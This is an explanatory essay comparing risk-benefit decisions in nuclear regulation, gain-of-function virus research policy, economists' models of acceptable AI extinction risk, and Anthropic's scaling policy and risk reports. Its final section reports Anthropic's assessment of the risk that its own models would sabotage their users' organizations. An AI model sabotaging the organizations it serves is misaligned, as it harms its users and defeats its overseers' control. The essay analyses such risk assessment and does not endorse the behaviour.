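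The second is to abolish the justification procedure for new light-water reactors, such as the EPR and the AP1000. The taskforce called it "duplicative" because other stages already serve its purpose. The 2010 decisions lend this some support, since a minister could have given most of their analysis elsewhere. Planning law also allows a minister to refuse a station whose harms outweigh its benefits, but the minister must generally follow a national policy statement that already sets out the government's policy on nuclear power.

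The UK government has accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. For light-water reactors, the reforms would remove the requirement for a minister to state in writing that a design's benefits outweigh its harm to health.

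## The US risk and benefit assessment of gain-of-function virus research

Britain had separate groups of officials assess the risks and benefits of a reactor, whereas the US government commissioned a single study of both for gain-of-function research. In this debate, the term means altering a virus so that it gains a new property, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters say the work shows which natural strains to watch and helps people prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident or a theft could start a pandemic. AI developers face a similar choice, in which the catastrophe is improbable, much of the benefit is future knowledge, and experts disagree about both the risk and the benefit.

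### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

The argument began in late 2011, when word spread that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed the two papers. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

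Anthony Fauci, who ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), wrote later in 2012 that he had said "the benefits of such experiments and the resulting knowledge outweigh the risks". Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist, quotes the line in *The Fauci factor* and objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis. He is a committed opponent of the research, but he is right that the government commissioned its study only after the controversy had started.

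By 2014, critics had been publishing estimates of the danger of gain-of-function research for about two years. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) estimated the chance that such research would cause a pandemic within ten years at as high as 27%. That summer, federal laboratories had several safety lapses, including the mishandling of anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. In October the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The critics' estimates may have contributed to the decision, but the lapses were the more obvious trigger. The government did not say what level of risk would let the research resume.

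### Two estimates of the same danger

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who headed a center for health security in Baltimore, made the best-known estimate. They sent it to the board as a formal comment in November 2014, after the pause had begun. It appeared the next month as Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

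expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths in the pandemic

They estimated the chance of infection from US government records of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Workers there caught four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years between 2004 and 2010, or one every 500 laboratory-years. They took their estimate of the chance that an infection would spread widely, 5% to 60%, from published simulations. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The upper death rate, 60%, was roughly the rate among people known to have caught H5N1.

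Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that one laboratory-year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus might have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of killing 20 million to 1.6 billion people, or between 2,000 and 1.6 million expected deaths. Their first version gave the lowest death toll as 2 million, which at 0.01% would mean only 200 expected deaths. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) corrected the figure two months later.

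The highest estimate is 800 times the lowest. The two differ by a factor of 80 in pandemic deaths and about 10 in the chance of spread, but use the same accident rate. Fouchier disputed that rate, calculating that his own laboratory would have an infection less than once in a million years, a rate 2,000 times lower.

Part of the gap arises because Fouchier counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to the most dangerous agents, so four infections in seven years is 1 per 17,500 person-years. For a laboratory with ten workers, like his, that is 1 infection every 1,750 years, only 3.5 times rarer than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated. The remaining factor of nearly 600 must come from adjustments to the recorded rate, including one for the extra precautions at Erasmus.

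In *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered that many people with access to a laboratory spend little time in it. They preferred the record of NIAID's laboratories, where workers caught 3 infections in 634,500 hours, a risk of about 1% for each 2,000 hours of work. American laboratories had reported no accidental infections with viruses in the period, but they pointed out that the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 667 per laboratory-year, close to the one Fouchier rejected. By a standard rule, the highest plausible rate of an event nobody has seen is 3 divided by the number of observations, here about 2,000 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories commonly underreport them.

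Their reply also shows how uncertain their own figure of 1 in 500 a year was. At the NIAID rate, a laboratory with ten people working full time in containment would have an infection about every ten years, which is nearly 50 times as often. Fouchier's laboratory was probably safer than average because it had added precautions, but confirming a rate of one in a million a year would take millions of laboratory-years. He was also assessing his own laboratory, so he had the same incentive to estimate low as an AI company assessing its own model.

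Lynn Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calculated the expected deaths if Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year were right. Klotz (2015) assumed that 30 laboratories worked for ten years, which gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of an escape. He also assumed that one escape in ten would cause a pandemic that killed 140 million people. The result was 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. The table applies his assumptions about spread and deaths to three infection rates and values each death at the illustrative $13 million used earlier.

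| Chance of infection per laboratory-year | Basis | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Implied minimum benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | US accident records | 28,000 | $364 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | A tenth of that rate | 2,800 | $36 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | Fouchier's figure for his laboratory | 14 | $182 million |

In a letter to the board, included in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), Klotz complained that Fouchier's response never addressed the deaths. Fouchier would not have accepted the figure of 14 deaths, because he also thought an infected worker in his laboratory was very unlikely to start an outbreak. But his infection rate alone doesn't show that the research is worth doing, because on Klotz's assumptions each laboratory's work would still have to be worth $182 million a year.

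### What Gryphon measured

The board's first task was to advise on how to design an independent assessment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to conduct it. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarized the eight-month study for the board. Rocco Casagrande led the study, which had three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a semi-quantitative assessment of theft and deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits.

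Gryphon could model accidents as a chain of events, from a laboratory mistake to an infected worker, a local outbreak and a pandemic. Deliberate misuse is harder to quantify because it depends on what thieves and terrorists want and can do, so there is no steady rate to estimate.

The study measured how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified virus instead of a natural one, which avoids the dispute over accident rates. If a modified strain is twice as likely to spread after an escape and would kill three times as many people, its risk is six times that of the natural strain. This holds whether laboratories have an infection every 500 years or every million years, because the accident rate is the same for both strains and cancels out of the ratio.

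However, nobody can weigh "six times" against a benefit. If one in ten escapes of the natural strain caused a pandemic that killed a million people, the modified strain would add 1,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year at the higher accident rate and half a death at Fouchier's rate. To decide whether the research is worthwhile, a government needs the absolute risk, which the experts disputed.

The result also depends on which natural strain is the baseline. At a National Academies symposium in March 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic flu, which scientists had reconstructed in 2005. Many modified strains seem to add only modestly to the danger when compared with that virus, which killed tens of millions, but the same strains could look alarming when compared with seasonal flu.

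Gryphon described the benefits in words, much as AI developers do now. It reviewed which scientific and public health questions the research could help answer, such as how to choose vaccine strains, and whether safer methods could answer them. It had good reason not to put a number on the benefits, because nobody can count how often a given finding about a virus leads to a better vaccine, and the benefit may depend on a pandemic that never comes.

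Even a rough number would have been useful, though. Suppose a year's work in one laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a finding that later saves 100,000 more lives than safer research would have. The expected benefit is then 100 lives. On Klotz's assumptions, the research would be worthwhile only if the chance of infection were below about 1 in 140,000 per laboratory-year. The experts could have argued about whether a laboratory met that threshold, and anyone who thought the benefit was ten times larger could have raised the threshold tenfold.

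Wain-Hobson objects that Gryphon's report is mainly about biological risks and that there was "never any weighing" of them against the benefits, which he considers illusory. Lipsitch and his coauthors took a more careful position, according to *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a separate ethical analysis for NIH. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, the postwar rules for experiments on people, to argue that risky research is justified only if safer work could not bring the same benefits. They wanted reviewers to count only a study's marginal benefits, and they considered the most dangerous experiments unjustified unless an objective, quantitative analysis proved otherwise.

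Under that rule, an unmeasured benefit counts against the research, while Fauci's earlier statement had treated it as large enough to justify the risk. A qualitative assessment can't settle which default is right. Lipsitch and his coauthors may have demanded an analysis that no one could supply, since it would need the numbers that are hardest to find. But the burden of proof seems to belong with whoever wants to expose other people to the risk of a pandemic.

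Publishing the report let outsiders check its assessment of the risks. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) bases its own analysis of accident risk largely on Gryphon's figures. Klotz had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he covered only Chapter 6.

### Rules written in words

The board finished its advice in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that reviewers should judge the risks and benefits of each one. Gryphon's comparisons probably mattered most, because they helped the board separate the worrying experiments from the rest. The board did not recommend a maximum probability of a pandemic.

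In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lifted the pause and adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals. A department panel had to judge whether a study's potential benefits to society justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that a virus met the framework's definition only if it was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". Two reviewers could apply that definition in good faith and reach opposite decisions if one believed Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other believed Fouchier.

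Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The magazine also reported that the panel never vetted NIAID-funded research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Federal health officials have denied that this work was gain-of-function research under their rules. The dispute was about what the definition covered, so the public could not settle it by checking a number.

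In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to make the review process more transparent and to publish each review before the research began. They also wanted a senior official to sign off on every approval. These changes would have let outsiders see which risks the panel had accepted and for which benefits.

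In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that combined the rules for dangerous pathogens with those for other research open to misuse. It asked institutions for a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and again set no numerical limit. *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set the policy's effective date as 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace the policy and suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work.

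The suspicion that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory had by then changed the politics of the issue. The order did not rest on a new estimate of the risk. NIH carried out the order in June 2025. The agency's definition, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, covered any research that made a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible, even if the resulting agent could not cause a pandemic.

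### The 2026 policy

The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than fourteen months. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued on 20 July and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, together with the possibility of "significant negative societal consequences". Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is generally exempt.

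The policy's example of a significant consequence for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Research has the "potential" for a listed outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not specify how likely the resulting harm to society must be. So if a laboratory expects an escape once in a million years, neither the laboratory nor its critics can tell from the text whether that risk is low enough.

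The policy treats benefits inconsistently. Its opening says that research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks should not happen "in any circumstance", and its main table lists the dangerous category as prohibited. But a footnote to the definition says that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, describes the ban in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as covering research with the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". Either the officials who wrote the ban had already judged the benefits too small, or each reviewer has to make that judgment again. Either way, the policy does not state how large the benefits are.

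For research that only might fall into the dangerous category, the process is more detailed:

1. The lead scientist and a review committee at the same institution write an initial risk-benefit analysis.
2. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A single national review body, made up of officials and outside experts, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
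4. The funding agency decides.

Grant applicants therefore assess the risks and benefits of their own research. To discourage dishonesty, the policy provides for audits of up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declare safe, and bans of up to five years on federal funding for violators. Neither measure gives scientists a way to compare a chance of a pandemic with a possible vaccine.

The review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. The policy does not require anyone to publish the risk-benefit assessments themselves, so a reader of the annual report may learn that the body approved a project without learning what risk it accepted or what benefit it expected.

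The policy's most explicit comparison of benefits and risks is in its rule for emergencies. Agency heads may ask for a faster review if a project's potential benefits exceed its potential risks and the project is either needed for a declared health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security. They must make that judgment before the expert body has examined the project.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed projects that might fall under the ban as paused until NIH set its own requirements. The policy contains no estimate of the knowledge or vaccines lost to that delay, or of the expected deaths it prevents.

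## Economists' calculations of how much AI catastrophe risk its benefits would justify

The firm that studied virus research for the US government quantified the risks but described the benefits in words. A few academics have quantified both for AI and combined them in a single equation. None had a decision to make, so they could choose their assumptions freely, and they published their algebra.

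Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known attempt at this calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), he asked how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. He said he wanted to clarify the economic forces involved, not to settle whether to shut AI down. An economics journal later published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

### The stopping rule

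In Jones's first model, each year of using the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance r that everyone dies. When society stops using the AI, consumption per person stays permanently at the level it has reached.

One more year of AI therefore makes every later year richer by g, but it also puts every later year at risk. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. A statistical life worth about $10 million, spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old American might have left, comes to $250,000 a year. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so v is about 6. Society should continue as long as

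g ÷ r > v

If g = 10% and r = 1%, one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption. Jones values a year of life at about six times annual consumption, so the 1% risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the extra year is worth having. Population size cancels out because each person both shares the gain and runs the risk, so Jones doesn't need to put a total price on human extinction.

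As people get richer, v rises, because each year of life becomes more enjoyable and an extra dollar matters less. With these numbers society should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth, which Jones describes with a standard parameter called risk aversion. He considers values of 1 and above. At 1, utility (the economist's measure of well-being) is logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then

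- with logarithmic utility, v = 6 + ln c
- with risk aversion of 2, v = 7c − 1

Both formulas give v = 6 today, when c is 1. In the logarithmic case, v reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33%. With risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 when c is 11 ÷ 7, or 1.57. That takes only 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is 4.4%, which Jones rounds to 4%. With risk aversion of 3, he gets 2.4 years and a 2% chance.

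### Why the curve matters so much

The three cases have the same growth, yearly risk and starting value of life, and differ only in the value of future wealth. With risk aversion of 2, a person today has 6 units of well-being a year, and infinite consumption would raise that to only 7, so gaining the extra unit would not justify a large risk of losing the other 6. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, so even a person 20 times richer than today still gains a full unit each time consumption multiplies by 2.7.

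There is little evidence for choosing between the curves at the income levels in the model, which involves 55-fold growth, because American income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because a society with logarithmic utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI delivered infinite consumption at once, which he calls "unappealing". This judgment is reasonable, but it means that his view of the answer helps determine the assumption that produces it.

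The yearly risk matters just as much. Jones tried 1% and 2%, both of which he called "completely made up". The table shows the results of his formula for two more values, with growth still at 10%.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Years of use, logarithmic utility | Total risk accepted | Years of use, risk aversion of 2 | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
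| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |

Above a yearly risk of about 1.7%, society should never start using AI. Below that, a safer AI leads to a larger total risk in the logarithmic case, because society uses it for longer. So the model has no fixed risk tolerance that a regulator could publish. Fischhoff's driver likewise had no single acceptable level of risk.

### When AI also makes people live longer

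Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and in some versions the death rate halves. Jones adds up the discounted well-being of everyone alive in each future year and finds the highest risk at which the gamble is still worth taking. The table shows the sums for risk aversion of 2, in units that make a year of life today worth 6.

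| Scenario | Total well-being per person alive today | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325.0 | |
| AI, 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI, infinite consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| AI, 10% growth, death rate halved | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| AI, ordinary 2% growth, death rate halved | 438.1 | 25.8% |

The acceptable risk is 1 − (325 ÷ total). Jones reports the first three cutoffs, and the last row comes from applying his formula to a case he did not consider. An AI that halved the death rate but did nothing for the economy would justify almost as much risk as one that also improved the economy. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change how many years people live, so the ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't limit the value of longer lives.

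That comparison assumes ordinary growth without AI. Assuming no growth without AI raises the cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 12%, because it credits AI with gains that would have come anyway. The first model has this flaw, since it assumes that a society that never starts AI stays at today's consumption forever. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added growth without AI to Jones's model and found that it weakens the case for taking large risks. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing AI, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases where the original ones did not.

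### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income should go to reducing the danger. As in a regulatory impact analysis, the benefit of this spending is the deaths it avoids. The baseline leaves out any growth or longer lives that AI might bring. Jones counts only people alive today and values each life at about $10 million, based on American estimates.

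He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per head, which is about $85,000. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that the 4% was well chosen.

The full model depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which Jones had to guess. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output a year,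 but it was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the highest possible risk in the simulations from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The baseline figures do not seem to fit together. Cutting a person's risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. But spending 15.8% of $85,000 costs about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade, four times the benefit. The formula in the March 2025 draft appears to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. Even spending 1% of output a year would be worthwhile only if the money reduced risk about two and a half times as effectively as Jones assumed, which is quite possible, since nobody has measured its effect.

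In the abstract of the book chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he considered. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said he couldn't give the exact number (Gilson 2026). One can still make a rough case for spending more despite the arithmetic problem, because the simple multiplication does not depend on the model. But the multiplication shows only that eliminating the whole risk would be worth a great deal, not that any available spending would eliminate it.

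### Bostrom's calculation in years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom left money out and counted years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumed that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

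(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of killing everybody below 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the cutoff falls to 33%. Bostrom likens the choice to surgery for a fatal heart condition, since everyone alive will die anyway, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

The 97% figure depends heavily on how much people discount the future. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a discount rate of 3% a year is enough to lower the cutoff to 44%. Centuries of extra life then count for little, because some of those years are more than a thousand years away.

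Most of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is about when to launch. Waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and multiplying this by the 80% chance that the launch would have gone well gives a loss of 2 points. The gain and loss are about equal, so it is nearly time to launch. The paper's exact answer is to wait eight months, or 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%. Bostrom reports these waiting times, which sound moderate, but either one means launching with about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

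Later versions of Bostrom's model add discounting, a better quality of life after a successful launch, and a mild preference for more certain outcomes. With the same safety progress, the risk at launch is still about 20%. The result changes more when he assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He then favors finishing the system quickly and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

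Other economists have found reasons both to wait and to hurry. According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that delaying a technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggested that faster growth might be safer, because it shortens the period in which a society can build dangerous technology but isn't yet rich enough to spend adequately on protection.

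### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the risk probabilities that all of these models use as inputs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, and no known physical laws describe AI well enough for them to calculate the odds, as astronomers might for an asteroid impact.

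Jones's results support part of this. In the logarithmic case, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the optimal choice from accepting a 33% total chance of catastrophe to accepting none, and no evidence can distinguish those two rates.

In a reply posted under the essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that they would make matters worse. He suggested policies that help across a range of estimates. Others have defended the forecasts because a stated probability lets people check later who was right, but that works poorly for extinction, since nobody would be left to check.

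A cutoff also requires less evidence than an estimate, because a government using Jones's 4.9% needs to know only whether the risk is above or below it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Both are above the cutoff for growth alone and well below the 29% cutoff for growth with longer lives. So on these figures the decision depends on whether AI would halve the death rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of extinction risk applies at least as strongly to that question and to Bostrom's 1,400 years.

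### Future generations

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future people. He notes that his earlier work counted them and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes humanity more likely to survive. Jones's spending model also leaves them out of its baseline. When he adds as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a person today, the recommended spending rises from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

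Giving more weight to future people can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. Jones's second model includes people born later, and he tested the effect of discounting their well-being much less. With infinite consumption as the only benefit, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it would reach zero with no discounting. If the death rate is also halved, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The birth rate in the model stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the well-being of all those additional people counts as a benefit. Jones checked this with a simpler example in which the number of births is fixed and lives become twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction. Many people who worry about future generations want humanity to survive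 rather than to be as numerous as possible, so that answer hardly reflects their concern.

One reply to the objection is that governments already count fewer people than Bostrom does. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper pointed out that voters and governments care relatively little even about living people in other countries. That is true, but it doesn't justify the practice. In a better reply, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that full concern for future people would require extreme sacrifices that democratic governments cannot demand of the present generation. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

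Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, all of his cutoffs are too high.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average over everyone can hide large differences between people. Suppose, in Bostrom's simple model, that AI would add 20 years to each person's life. Someone with 5 years left gains life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 80%, but a child with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

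Income has a similar effect in Jones's first model. With risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%. The limit is 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average, though a launch exposes both people to the same risk.

The argument that the poor would gain most assumes that the growth and the medicines reach them. Jones assumes that consumption is shared equally, and Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the longer lives. Bostrom mentions that the leading country and the people who build the system might profit more than others, but leaves that outside his paper. If a poor country receives cheaper software but no rejuvenation treatment, its people run the full risk for a small part of the benefit. Fischhoff's standard is that a technology should benefit each member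 of society, so a favorable average would not meet it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is one of the people whose lives Bostrom's paper counts. At 58, he is older than the average person in the model, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should be readier than most to launch soon. But in his response to the paper, he wrote that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom could answer that a person's fear doesn't change his life expectancy, but Häggström clearly doesn't accept the risk, and none of the calculations includes a way for people to refuse it.

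### Assumptions exposed and added

Each calculation makes explicit at least one assumption that a developer's general claims about growth or cures would leave vague, but it also adds an assumption that is easy to miss.

| Calculation | Whose welfare counts | Benefit assumed | Assumption it exposes | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's first model | A constant population | 10% growth | How much more wealth is worth to people who are already rich | No growth without AI |
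| Jones's second model | Everyone alive now or later, discounted | Faster growth, and in some versions half as many deaths | Longer life, not wealth, justifies the large risks | Extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths |
| Jones's spending model | People alive today, at American values | A lower risk of extinction | How much safety is worth at the price of life officials already use | How well safety spending works |
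| Bostrom's model | People alive today | Lives of up to 1,400 years | Delay also costs lives | Everyone gets the treatments |

Neither Jones nor Bostrom claims that his numbers should decide policy, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong that his equations leave out. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the paper in favor of speeding up AI without mentioning its conditions. Someone replied that the focus on existing people is one part of a more complicated moral view and is worth studying separately. The critic's worry is realistic, because "97%" is much easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it, a life expectancy of 1,400 years and a zero discount rate.

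## Anthropic's risk reports and their risk-benefit determinations

Unlike Jones and Bostrom, Anthropic has AI models to release, the Claude models, and it has promised to explain publicly whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. The promise is part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules first issued in September 2023. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, commits Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

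### What the policy requires

In each report, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, which it calls absolute risk, for every threat the report covers, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by its own models. It must also give an overall risk assessment and a risk-benefit determination, in which it explains "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide how it affects releases. They then share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

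The policy requires a fuller analysis of benefits only if Anthropic has judged that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and is defending its decision partly on the ground that its own marginal risk is low. Anthropic then has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of keeping its models or building better ones, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument is a major part of its defense, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

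Higher stakes justify demanding more explanation. But the policy doesn't define "high", and Anthropic decides when the industry has reached it. If the company rated the risk "medium", it would still have to publish only the short determination.

Anthropic introduced this arrangement in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Under the previous version, it had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

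Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone. One firm commitment to delay applies if Anthropic builds a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

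*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. That seems fair as a judgment on the promises. But under the old policy no benefit could justify an unacceptable risk, so Anthropic never had to describe one that would. Fischhoff made a similar complaint about standards that seem to deny that tradeoffs exist. Under the new policy, Anthropic admits that it might accept a high risk in return for some benefit, so it has to say what that benefit is.

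### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rates four threats without giving a probability for any of them. Anthropic judged the risk that its models would sabotage their users' organizations to be "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they would help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low". For novel weapons, its rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

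The report does put a number on the severity of sabotage, since Anthropic focuses on sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50%. That figure is relative, like the virus ratios in the Gryphon study. A 50% increase would add 1 in 20,000 if the likelihood was 1 in 10,000 to begin with, and 1 in 20 if it was 1 in 10. The reader cannot tell which starting likelihood Anthropic has in mind.

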